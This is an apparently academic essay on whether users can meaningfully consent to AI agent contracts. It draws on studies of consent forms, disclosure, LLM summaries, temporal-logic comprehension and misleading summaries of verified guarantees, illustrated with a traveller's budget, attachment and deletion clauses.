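Medical researchers have tested understanding more thoroughly than lawyers have, because they need informed consent to enrol anyone in a trial. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, cite earlier international figures in which only 53.1% of participants understood randomisation and only 38.5% understood the risks. A patient who doesn't understand that randomisation assigns treatments by chance may believe that her doctor chose the drug because it suits her.

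Emanuel and colleagues took the 21-page consent form from a real trial of a stroke-prevention drug and wrote two simpler versions. The medium-length version used short sentences, common words, tables of risks and a timeline of clinic visits. The short version followed a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed. The researchers randomly assigned 334 adults to one of the three forms, asked them to imagine they were considering joining the trial, and gave them 14 questions about it.

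| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Estimated reading time | 31 min | 17 min | 6 min |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Correct answers | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Named the most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

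People who read the medium form answered about two more of the 14 questions correctly, a substantial gain for a change that takes almost no effort. Those who read the short form scored no better overall than those who read the long one, so a form can be cut too much. But people learned about as much from the short form in a fifth of the time. The study used page timers to encourage people to read everything, but someone at home who will spend only six minutes on a form would probably learn more from the short one.

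The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who designs approval screens. Readers of the long form got a third of the answers wrong, and more than two thirds could not name the main risk, yet 93% felt well informed. A provider that only asked users whether they felt informed would have rated all three forms excellent.

The participants were healthy people with no real decision to make, and they knew the researchers would assess their comprehension. They could not look back at the form, so some wrong answers may reflect poor memory. The medium form also did not close the gap between more and less educated readers. Still, Emanuel and colleagues explain that earlier trials have worse problems. Ethics boards often insisted on adding their own standard paragraphs, so different hospitals tested different forms. Some trials had no control group, and in others the staff talked to patients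 before the test, so the effect of the form could not be separated from that of the conversation.

Talking with patients may well be the better method. A review by Nishimura and colleagues of 54 interventions from randomised trials found that simplified forms significantly improved understanding, according to *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study of consent in Romania. The review also favoured extended discussion with staff. In a conversation, patients can ask about whatever puzzles them, and a good nurse notices when they look lost. But discussion takes staff time, and its quality depends on who is talking.

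A conversation can also include a check called teach-back, in which the nurse asks the patient to explain the trial in her own words, corrects what she got wrong, and asks again. For the traveller, the question might be "What happens if the hotel wants its money at check-in?" If she replies that the assistant would refuse to book it, the provider knows exactly which sentence she misunderstood. If asked "Do you understand the budget?", she would just have said yes. Teach-back can still fail, because a person can repeat a sentence she does not understand, and someone in a hurry gives answers too brief to show whether she understands.

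Sometimes people struggle to understand a consent form because they don't read its language well. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* describes a simulated consultation about cancer treatment with 91 people who had limited English. Of those given a bilingual form, 60.0% understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 34.8% of those given one only in English. This 25-point gain is larger than the one Emanuel and colleagues achieved by rewriting, though the sample was small.

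### When information changes nothing

In the stroke trial, 29.1% of those who read the long form said they would be likely to join, compared with about 19% in each of the other groups. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the people who understood more did not clearly decide differently. Tamar Krishnamurti reported a similar pattern at a US Federal Trade Commission workshop, recorded in *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016). People engaged far more with consent materials designed around patients, but she found no difference in the factors critical to their decisions.

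The software studies suggest the same thing. Marotta-Wurgler found that people who opened a licence were equally likely to buy the product whether its terms were fair or one-sided. In the 2009 data of Bakos and colleagues, 6 of the 49 shoppers who opened a licence (12%) went on to the checkout, compared with 9% of those who didn't. But 49 people is a very small sample, and opening a licence for half a minute doesn't show that someone understood it.

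Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested standard ways to simplify privacy notices. These included rewriting a notice according to the best practices that lawmakers and interest groups recommend, and using a warning box that lists only the data practices people would least expect. They found that these techniques neither inform people better nor prevent unwise behaviour to any useful extent.

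Ben-Shahar was already a well-known critic of disclosure, and the two researchers feared that readers would distrust a result that matched their expectations. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they therefore circulated the paper with its design before collecting any data. This makes it less likely that they chose the analysis to suit the conclusion. However, the simpler notices did not inform people better, so the experiment cannot show what well-informed people would have done.

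Disclosure can improve consent without changing the decision. A patient who learns the main risk of a drug and still wants to join the trial has given better consent than if she hadn't known the risk. Informed consent requires that people who would object to a term get the chance to refuse it, and an average over everyone can hide whether they got that chance. If 5% of travellers strongly object to an assistant that reads their private messages, a perfect disclosure would change only 5% of the decisions.

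### The argument against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and the law professor Carl Schneider made the general case against mandatory disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). Lawmakers like to require disclosure because it seems to respect people's choices and costs the government little. But disclosure works only if the lawmaker picks the right information, the company presents it clearly, and the customer reads it, understands it and uses it to decide. If each of these five steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, disclosure would work in about 33% of cases (0.8⁵), and the software studies suggest that 80% is far too high for the reading step.

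They also argue that disclosures compete with each other. Even a short notice adds to all the others a person receives, and most people do not want to make most of these decisions. A useless disclosure can also take the place of a rule that would have protected people. Ben-Shahar (2017) told a committee of the US Congress that decades of attempts to simplify disclosures had failed too, and advised it to look for other solutions.

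Defenders of disclosure reply that the texts were badly written, and the evidence on comprehension partly supports them. Moving definitions out of the middle of sentences helps, and the medium consent form helped a good deal, so simplification can work. But the people in these experiments had one text to read and knew that questions would follow. Nobody has shown that a well-written notice still works when it is the fifth one someone gets that day, which is the situation Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe.

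Ayres and Schwartz (2013), in *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, propose a way to disclose much less. Companies would periodically have to find out what their customers believe the contract contains. A term at least as good as the median customer expects would bind everyone, even if the company buried it. Only terms worse than expected would need a prominent warning. In the travel contract, the company would not have to mention the blocked $60 transfer, which people expect, but would have to warn them about the hotel bill. The proposal is a sensible way to choose what to disclose, but people may not act on the warnings, since Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested a similar warning box without success.

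### Can a few careful readers protect everyone?

Another reply is that most people don't need to read the terms. If enough customers read them and refuse bad ones, a company that offers everyone the same contract will improve it to keep those customers, and the customers who don't read will benefit too. Economists call this the informed-minority argument, and American judges have relied on it.

Bakos and colleagues tested whether the minority is large enough. A simplified version of their reasoning goes as follows. A company sells a program at price p. Each copy costs it b with bad terms and g with good terms, where g is higher than b. A share r of the customers read the terms, and all of these refuse to buy if the terms are bad. Good terms then pay for themselves if

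p − g ≥ (1 − r)(p − b), or equivalently r ≥ (g − b) / (p − b)

Suppose that the program sells for $50, a copy costs almost nothing to make, and better terms would cost the company $1 per copy. The company would have a financial reason to offer better terms only if at least 2% of customers read the terms and refused to buy because of them. If only 0.2% do, the company will keep the bad terms, because it loses two sales in every 1,000, worth $100, while better terms for everyone would cost it $1,000.

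The economists who proposed the argument gave an example in which 20% to 30% of customers had to be informed. Bakos and colleagues found a hundredth of that share. They estimated the cost to sellers of including technical support and concluded that a seller would rather lose every customer who reads the terms than include it. This would probably hold even if readers were ten times as common. They add that companies may still offer decent terms to protect their reputation, so a lack of readers does not prove that the terms are bad.

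The argument is even weaker for a contract tailored to one user. Nobody else reads the traveller's list of approved addresses or knows that $500 is more than she can afford, so other careful readers can't protect her from a mistake in those terms. The argument also depends on companies being unable to tell who reads the contract, but a provider's software could record how long she keeps it open and offer stricter protection only to people who read closely.

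Much of her contract is the same for every customer, though, including the definition of "payment" and the assumption that the assistant cannot bypass the checked tools. A few auditors, journalists or expert users could put pressure on the provider over these terms, as long as the provider publishes them and other customers hear about the complaint. That is a good reason to keep the definitions standard and let users change only the numbers and lists.

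### Summaries written by language models

A language model can rewrite any contract in seconds, at whatever reading level the reader wants. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) observes that a model can also collect details scattered across a privacy policy and point out vague words such as "may". Most research so far has evaluated the models' output, with much less testing of how well readers understand it.

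The largest test of readers comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Gemini to simplify 31 difficult texts, aiming to lose no information. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the originals, the simplified versions or both. Participants answered two multiple-choice questions after each text, each with five options. Nobody answered questions about a field they had been educated in.

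Among people who could see the text while answering, the simplified version raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles but only 3.5 points for legal documents, which included contracts and housing documents. These figures overstate how much readers understood, because a random guess is right one time in five. If everyone who did not know an answer guessed at random, simplification raised the share who knew it from about 30% to 35%.

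People felt a larger improvement than their comprehension scores showed. Their confidence rose by 0.24 points on a scale from −2 to 2, and they found the task clearly easier. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension and that researchers should measure both. On an approval screen, a summary that raises people's confidence without much improving their understanding could do harm, because confident readers have less reason to ask questions.

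The participants were paid survey-takers with no interest in the texts, which probably lowered the scores for both versions. When pilot studies asked participants to answer in their own words, many wrote too little to be useful, so written teach-back may need readers who care about the outcome. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is long out of date, and newer models will make fewer mistakes when they simplify texts. Fewer mistakes alone will not make hurried readers pay attention.

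Work on medical consent forms has the same imbalance between satisfaction and tested understanding. Waters (2025), in *AI meets informed consent*, describes a project in which GPT-4 summarised the consent forms of cancer trials and wrote questions to check patients' understanding. The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that more than 80% of the people surveyed said the summaries had improved their understanding. Emanuel and colleagues, however, found that people rate their own understanding about as favourably after a bad form as after a good one. GPT-4 also made errors when it went beyond the original text.

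The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) reports that GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of surgical consent forms from 15 academic medical centres from school grade 13.9 to 8.9. In a Korean study of liver operations, a model shortened the sentences, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower than before. Studies in plastic, oral and general surgery also produced shorter or more readable documents, but none of them showed that patients understood more.

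There is good evidence that language models make texts easier to read, and some evidence that readers then understand slightly more. For legal texts, the measured gain is small.

### How far this applies to agent contracts

An agent contract can be much shorter than a software licence, and the traveller has more reason to read it. Most licence terms matter only in a dispute, which is rare, but her budget clause affects every payment the assistant tries to make. People who skip licences may therefore read a contract like hers, although nobody has tested this on a large scale.

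Personalisation should help with the terms she supplies herself. She does not have to learn that the limit is $500, because she chose the figure. But she did not choose the definition of "payment", and seeing her own figure beside it may make her wrongly think she knows the whole clause. The studies of consent forms used the same text for everyone, so they don't show whether this happens. Personalisation also makes testing harder. A provider can try out one standard form on 300 people, but if each customer has a different contract, it can only test the parts they share this way.

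Automatic enforcement makes some misunderstandings more harmful and others less so. A hotel clerk can waive a cancellation fee when a guest has plainly misread the rules, and a court can refuse to enforce an outrageous term, but a checker does neither. If the traveller forgets that the attachment clause covers her own work address, the assistant cannot send her the itinerary, even though she would obviously want it. She will find out at once, however, and can correct the list. When the contract is looser than she thinks, nothing gets blocked, so she gets no warning, as happened with the $260 hotel reservation. People will therefore learn about clauses that are too strict much faster than about clauses that are too loose, which are the ones that put their consent in doubt.

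The largest difference between medical consent forms and agents' contracts is how often they change. A patient usually reads one consent form, with time to think and someone to ask. An agent's contract may change whenever the provider adds a tool or the user starts a new kind of task. If it took five minutes to read and changed every week, reading it would take more than four hours a year, for one agent. People will not do that, and the licence studies suggest they will agree without reading. Showing only what has changed would save most of the time, but a small change can alter what an old clause means. For example, if the mail tools gain a function that forwards messages automatically, the traveller's mail is less safe than when she approved the deletion clause, even though the clause's wording is the same.

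Adding a summary to the full contract would not solve this by itself. Emanuel and colleagues note that when a consent form comes with a short summary, participants routinely agree without reading the form. If the traveller were given three lines of temporal logic with a plain-language summary, she would probably ignore the logic too, and so miss anything the summary left out.

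## Can people tell what a formal specification allows?

The three lines of temporal logic have one exact meaning, whereas lawyers can argue for years about what a software licence means by "reasonable efforts". But if the traveller did read the formula, she would still have to work out which runs of the assistant it permits, and there are usually far too many to check one by one. A single permitted run that she would hate is enough to make the contract a bad one, and finding ten harmless runs doesn't rule that out.

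Engineers distinguish validation, which checks that a specification matches what people want, from verification, which checks only that a system matches its specification. Software can do the verification, but Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, because what she wants exists only in her head.

### Always, eventually and until

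The traveller's clauses use only one temporal operator, "always". Many other rules need "eventually" or "until".

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G x (always) | x holds at every step | G ¬Call(delete): the assistant never calls the deletion tool |
| F x (eventually) | x holds at least once, now or later | F receipt: the assistant forwards a receipt at some point |
| x U y (until) | y happens at some point, and x holds at every step before it | ¬pay U confirm: see below |

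"Eventually" sets no deadline. It also lets one event satisfy several requirements, which can surprise people. Suppose the traveller's employer wants a receipt for each payment, and the provider writes G (pay → F receipt). A run with two payments followed by one receipt satisfies this formula, because the receipt comes after both payments. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes the same problem for a robot that picks up and delivers objects. The paper's software shows the user a run with two pickups and one delivery, and when she rejects it, the software discards the formula that allowed it.

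An ordinary sentence can also have more than one formal reading. For example, "The assistant makes no payment until the traveller confirms" has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading, ¬pay U confirm, requires her to confirm at some point. The weak reading, ¬pay W confirm, also allows runs in which she never confirms, as long as the assistant never pays.

| Run | Strong reading | Weak reading |
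|---|---|---|
| Search, confirm, pay | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Search, pay, confirm | Broken | Broken |
| Search, then stop because she changes her mind | Broken | Satisfied |
| Confirm, pay $310, pay $150 | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The traveller almost certainly means the weak reading. It is also the only one a checker can enforce by blocking payments, since a checker can't make her confirm. But under both readings, one confirmation allows every later payment. If she wants to confirm each payment separately, she needs a different formula, and she may not realise this until the second payment goes through.

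### A game of capture the flag

Researchers in formal methods often call their specifications "interpretable", usually without checking. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. None had tested it on anyone but the authors. More recently, researchers have sometimes asked people for ratings instead. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students trained in a specification language rated how well specifications helped them understand programs. But such ratings can be high even when comprehension is poor, as they were for the consent forms.

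Siu and colleagues therefore ran their own test with 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers from the general public and others from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw a grid with a blue team, a flag and, in some cases, stationary red opponents. Beside it was a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to the operators above. For example, G₍₀,₁₀₎ (x < 4) means that a robot stays to the left of column 4 from step 0 to step 10.

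The blue team could follow any plan that satisfied the specification. To win, it had to avoid the red players, reach the flag and bring it home. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because blue wins whichever permitted plan it follows.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because it permits a plan with which blue loses.

Participants first learned the rules and the notation and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have averaged 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

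More often than not, participants correctly accepted valid specifications, but they also accepted ones that permitted a plan with which blue lost. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This bias towards acceptance is especially harmful to consent. A traveller who imagines the assistant buying a cheap flight will see that her contract permits it, and may approve the contract without imagining the hotel bill.

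Participants also could barely tell when they were wrong. Their average confidence was only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The 13 who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were very confident, with no detectable difference between right and wrong answers. Familiarity was associated with somewhat higher scores (a correlation of 0.28), so expertise helps, but an expert's confidence is not a good reason to trust her reading of a specification.

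### Literal English is not a summary

Participants saw each specification as a bare formula, a decision tree, or English text that replaced every symbol with words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the three formats, although people tended to prefer the English. Longer and more deeply nested specifications did not reliably lead to more mistakes either, but all the specifications were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

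It would be easy to conclude from this that plain language does not help, but the study tested only a literal translation. The attachment clause from the travel contract shows the difference:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Literal translation | Always: if the assistant calls the send tool and there is an attachment, then the recipients all belong to the set Listed. |
| Summary | The assistant can email files only to the three addresses below. It can type anything from your files into an email to anyone. |

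The literal version only replaces the symbols, so the reader still has to work out what the rule allows. The summary gives the reader important consequences that somebody has already worked out, including what the rule fails to prevent. In the game, such a summary might be "Blue may walk right next to a red player." Siu and colleagues did not test such summaries, so their study does not show whether they work. But participants who read English words still got most cases wrong, which shows that removing the symbols is not enough.

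English words can also introduce mistakes. Siu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s in which Rick Vinter and others tested computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. The scientists often used everyday rules of thumb instead of logic, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world. The traveller would make the same mistake if she gave "payment" its everyday meaning.

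### Showing one's working

A natural remedy is to have people try out the rules before they answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this with 55 adults and a similar game in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up from the same laboratory. Blue now had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. The specifications used words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY instead of symbols. Each participant judged ten specifications, choosing only between valid and invalid.

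One group only had to answer. The other two had to draw three permitted runs in which blue won before answering "valid", or one permitted run in which blue lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked that each run satisfied the specification.

| | Answer only | Draw runs | Draw runs, with software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 20 min | 36 min | 40 min |

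The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but drawing took about twice as long. These figures leave out eight people who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65%. This is higher than the 45% in the first study mainly because people chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50%.

Drawing may have helped so little because three winning runs cannot show that every permitted run wins. In the group without software checks, 34% of the runs people drew broke the specification. But when a specification was invalid, participants had drawn correct runs more often when they answered wrong than when they answered right. Those who drew correct runs but answered wrong understood the rules well enough to follow them and still missed the run in which blue lost.

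One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted the red players to catch it, then asking whether the specification would stop it. The traveller could similarly imagine an assistant that wants to waste her money and ask what the three clauses would let it do. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such cases and show them to people.

The acceptance bias did not reappear in this study, since accuracy did not differ reliably between valid and invalid specifications. People were again about equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

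### Mistakes by people who know the logic

The capture-the-flag players had to learn a notation and a game in one sitting, so perhaps people need more practice. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied people who already knew some temporal logic. The project began after two of the researchers heard a roboticist introduce the logic with a mistake that neither he nor his audience noticed. The team collected a preliminary set of misconceptions from 90 students in a university logic course, then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud.

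| Share of answers that were wrong | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Putting an English sentence into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Reading was much easier than writing, but even the researchers misread about one short formula in seven. If errors were independent, a reader with that error rate would have about a 61% chance (0.85³) of understanding three clauses without a mistake.

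The most common misreading concerned "until". About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 read the strong operator as the weak one, so they would have thought that ¬pay U confirm accepts a run in which the traveller never confirms. Two researchers did the same. Another mistake was to add an "always" that the formula did not contain. Without its G, the budget clause would be "paid ≤ 500", which applies only to the first step. The assistant has paid nothing at that point, so the clause would allow it to spend any amount later, but a reader who added the "always" would think the clause limited spending throughout.

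These tasks involved one formula's general meaning or one particular run, which is easier than judging all permitted runs, and people did better at them than at capture the flag. But Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about single runs and found signs of the same bias. Correct answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones, except for runs that broke the formula in one round. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the research to a version of the logic for runs that end, which suits an agent's tasks better than one for runs that go on forever.

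Restricting how people can write rules seems to help them get the rules right. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) compared temporal logic with an event-processing language and with ready-made patterns, similar to "A must come before B", in an experiment with 215 participants. Rules written with the patterns were more often correct. The participants were writing rules rather than approving them, but a provider that built every contract from a few well-tested patterns would also give its customers less to learn.

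Some evidence on untrained people is more encouraging. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no background in logic used an interface to build temporal-logic queries about a simulated car, and generally understood the results. Some confused being behind another car with being in front of it, and others ignored constraints they did not understand. People use a query to find examples of a certain behaviour, though, so they can succeed without considering everything the car might do.

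### Explanations beside the formula

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes that language models briefly explain each formula and show which part of the original sentence it came from. This should help someone trace a clause back to their own words. But the best recent test of explanations gives little reason to rely on them.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each participant saw about ten short programs, each paired with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of the program's result, and it resembles a clause in an agent contract.

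Programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. The worst result was for an assertion about a program that lists the items two lists share, without duplicates. The assertion wrongly failed whenever an item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of participants noticed, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same program. Experience made no detectable difference.

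The acceptance bias appeared again in a different task, among people who read code for a living. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the difference is large. Together with the 2023 result, this finding suggests that the bias is common, though the 2024 study shows that it is not inevitable.

The experiment's main purpose was to test explanations. Some assertions had no comment, and others had an English comment that was exact, too strict, too loose or wrong in both directions. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Comments that left out a condition led to significantly worse judgements than exact ones. They also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 without a comment.

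"The assistant cannot spend more than $500" has the opposite fault of sounding stricter than the clause it describes. The experiment found no reliable effect of overly strict comments on accuracy, but with only about 140 judgements for each type of comment, it could have missed a moderate one. The programmers could also compare the comment with the assertion in front of them, which the traveller cannot do if she does not read logic.

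In a separate session, ten other programmers explained their reasoning aloud. They did well when they could compare an assertion with the program's description item by item, and several quickly noticed that a required condition was missing. They had more trouble finding mistakes in how conditions work together. This suggests that if the traveller has a list of her concerns, she might notice that no clause mentions her private messages, but she might still overlook a problem in the definition of "paid".

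### When software works out the consequences

The explanations in that experiment described a rule, but readers had to work out its consequences themselves. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes PolicySummarizer, a tool that calculates the consequences of the access policies companies use to control who can open their files in the cloud. Such a policy consists of statements that allow or deny requests, and a request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

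In one example, a musician wants to publish some songs and lyrics. One statement lets everybody download everything, and another denies everybody everything except files in certain folders. Neither statement alone tells her what is public. PolicySummarizer combines them and produces this description:

`(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`

This is a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. This one matches the MP3 files in one folder and the text files in another. A language model shortens the description, and the tool checks the short version against an exact one calculated from the policy.

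Forty-one graduate students and current or former software engineers answered questions using the raw policies, then answered the same questions with PolicySummarizer. In an audit task, several restrictive statements distracted from a broad one that allowed access to every storage area. In a change-review task, participants compared two policies and listed which files had become accessible and which no longer were.

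| Task | Correct with raw policy | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 25 (61.0%) | 41 (100%) |
| Give an allowed example outside the reports folder | 29 (70.7%) | 35 (85.4%) |
| List newly accessible files | 18 (43.9%) | 39 (95.1%) |
| List files no longer accessible | 16 (39.0%) | 38 (92.7%) |

All the improvements except the one in the second row were statistically significant (p < 0.001). On the change-review task, average confidence rose from 2.81 to 4.00 out of 5, and this time accuracy rose too.

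Because everyone saw the raw policies first, some of the gain may come from having a second try. To estimate how much, Vatsa and colleagues assume that practice caused the whole improvement in the second row, where wrong answers fell from 12 to 6. If practice had also corrected half of the wrong answers in the last row, about 28 people would have answered correctly, but 38 did. Practice may help more on some tasks than on others, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

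The rise from 39% to 93% is less relevant to consent than it appears, because the change-review task did not test whether people would notice a dangerous change. The two policies looked different but allowed the same requests, so the right answer to both questions was "none". People who read the raw policies saw changes that did not exist. PolicySummarizer corrected this error, but a broken tool that always reported "no change" would have done just as well.

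The audit task is closer to the traveller's situation because its policy was too permissive. With PolicySummarizer, all 41 participants could list what the policy allowed, but six of them failed to give a correct example of an allowed file outside the reports folder. These six could report the rule but didn't apply it correctly to a case, which the traveller must do to work out whether the assistant may reserve a hotel room.

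The participants were also much better prepared than most travel assistant users. They rated their experience with Amazon's cloud services at about 3 out of 5 on average, and they could understand a regular expression, which most travellers could not. They were answering factual questions as auditors, not deciding whether to accept a risk to their own money. A file policy applies to one request at a time, whereas the budget clause depends on everything the assistant has already spent.

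For the traveller, the equivalent would be a list in ordinary English, calculated from the contract, of what the assistant can do with her money, files and mail. PolicySummarizer's check would not work directly on this list, because it compares two formal expressions, not English sentences.

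## How can a summary of a proved guarantee mislead?

A provider that describes the traveller's contract in English will want a sentence she can take in at a glance, such as this one:

> Your assistant will never spend more than $500, share your documents or delete your mail.

Each part of the sentence corresponds to a clause that the checking software enforces, but the sentence describes all three clauses incorrectly. The provider could still truthfully add that someone has proved the checker correct.

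The budget clause missed the hotel bill on the $570 trip. It would also miss any fuel and toll charges that a hire-car company adds afterwards.

The attachment clause lets the assistant send files to any address on her list. If her travel agent is on it, the assistant may send him her passport scan, her tax return or both. It can also type the contents of those files into an email to anyone.

The deletion clause blocks one tool, but the assistant may still be able to mark the airline's emails as spam, and many mail services erase spam automatically after about a month.

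All three limits also depend on assumption A, that every action passes through the checked tools.

### Five kinds of error

| Error | In the summary | In the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Lost assumption | "will never" | The limits hold only if every action passes through the checked tools. |
| Lost exception | "never share your documents" | Files may go to the listed addresses. |
| Widened promise | "never spend more than $500" | Payments through one tool total at most $500. |
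| Ambiguous word | "delete" | The clause covers one tool, while a reader may think of erasing, binning or hiding. |
| True but trivial | "never delete your mail", from a provider that never connected a deletion tool | The clause has nothing to block. |

Widened promises are probably the easiest to make by accident, because an editor or language model told to simplify will favour short, familiar words such as "spend".

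An ambiguous summary is harder to call wrong, because it may be correct in one sense. *Intent Formalization* gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Similarly, a $500 limit could apply to one trip or to each month, and the traveller may assume one meaning without noticing the other.

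A guarantee can also be trivial because its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose one line of a contract assumes that the payment tool reports every charge, and another assumes that hotels make charges that never appear in its reports. No run satisfies both assumptions, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover would accept the guarantee that the assistant never spends more than $0.

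Software can catch some of these cases. Dafny, the verifier Soteria uses to check plans, can warn about contradictory assumptions, according to its website (2023). It finds them by recording what each proof depends on. The same record shows which parts of a program no proof used, and a programmer could change those parts in any way without making verification fail. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* reports on this approach in a large body of industrial code. For the travel assistant, a similar analysis could list the functions that no clause restricts, such as reserving a room or creating a mail filter, so that the provider knows where its summary needs a warning.

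Experts can also fail to notice that a guarantee is trivial. In another example from *Intent Formalization*, a program had to list the items that two lists share. The specification required the result to contain only items that appear in both lists, without duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated test found the gap by replacing correct results with wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

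### Hidden permissions

Let C be the set of actions that the contract permits, and S the set that a reader of the summary would think it permits. Writing "\\" for "without", the two sets can differ in two ways:

- C \\ S contains hidden permissions, which are actions that the reader expects the software to block but that it allows.
- S \\ C contains imaginary permissions, which are actions that she expects it to allow but that it blocks.

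A summary can mislead by leaving out an action the guarantee allows, or by listing one it doesn't allow. Leaving out an allowed action does more harm, because the user gets no warning that the agent may take it, whereas she notices the other error as soon as the checker blocks the action.

A summary has no hidden permissions if C ⊆ S. But "The assistant may do anything" meets this condition and would be useless, so a good summary must also keep imaginary permissions rare. Nor does it have to mention everything. If M is the set of actions that could change the traveller's decision, a faithful summary needs

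(C \\ S) ∩ M = ∅

which means that no hidden permission matters to her. Assumptions need separate treatment, because they determine whether C describes the assistant's behaviour at all.

Researchers often measure how well two sets agree by their overlap, also called Jaccard similarity:

J(C, S) = |C ∩ S| / |C ∪ S|

This divides the number of actions in both sets by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the contract permits 100 actions:

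| Summary | In both sets | In either set | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits two ways of sorting search results | 98 | 100 | 0.98 |
| Omits the hotel reservation and the filter that hides mail | 98 | 100 | 0.98 |
| Describes all 100, plus two that the checker blocks | 100 | 102 | 0.98 |

All three summaries have the same score, although only the one that omits the hotel and the filter would undermine the traveller's consent. The measure counts every action equally, and it treats permissions missing from the summary the same as permissions the summary lists but the agent doesn't have.

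The problem gets worse when a rule covers a very large set. Suppose the assistant may read any file in a folder if the file's name is ten lower-case letters, and may also read one file called "passport". There are 26¹⁰ possible ten-letter names, or about 141 trillion, so a description that leaves out "passport" falls short of a perfect score by about seven parts in a quadrillion.

A more faithful summary of the travel contract might read:

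> The assistant can pay up to $500 through the payment tool. Bills you pay yourself, such as a hotel bill at check-in, do not count toward this limit. It can attach files only to emails to the three addresses below, but it can type anything from your files into an email to anyone. It cannot use the delete function, but it can hide messages or mark them as spam. These limits hold only if the assistant has no other way into your accounts. We have checked this, but nobody else has.

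This is about six times as long as the original. The provider could instead change the contract to make the short sentence more accurate. It could count bills that fall due later, as Ciliberto and colleagues do in their travel budget, and remove the spam and filter functions. "Never share your documents" would be much harder to enforce. A checker can compare an address with a list, but it cannot reliably recognise a document that the assistant has paraphrased.

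### Searching for the difference

A solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can search for hidden permissions directly. In an early account of PolicySummarizer, the tool that helped engineers read cloud policies, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, compare two policies by asking a solver for a request that one allows and the other does not. The same question works for a contract and its summary:

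Contract ∧ ¬Summary

For the budget clause, let "owed" be the payments made through the tool plus any bills that the traveller will have to pay later. She would probably understand "never spend more than $500" as owed ≤ 500. The solver then looks for a run in which

paid ≤ 500 ∧ owed > 500

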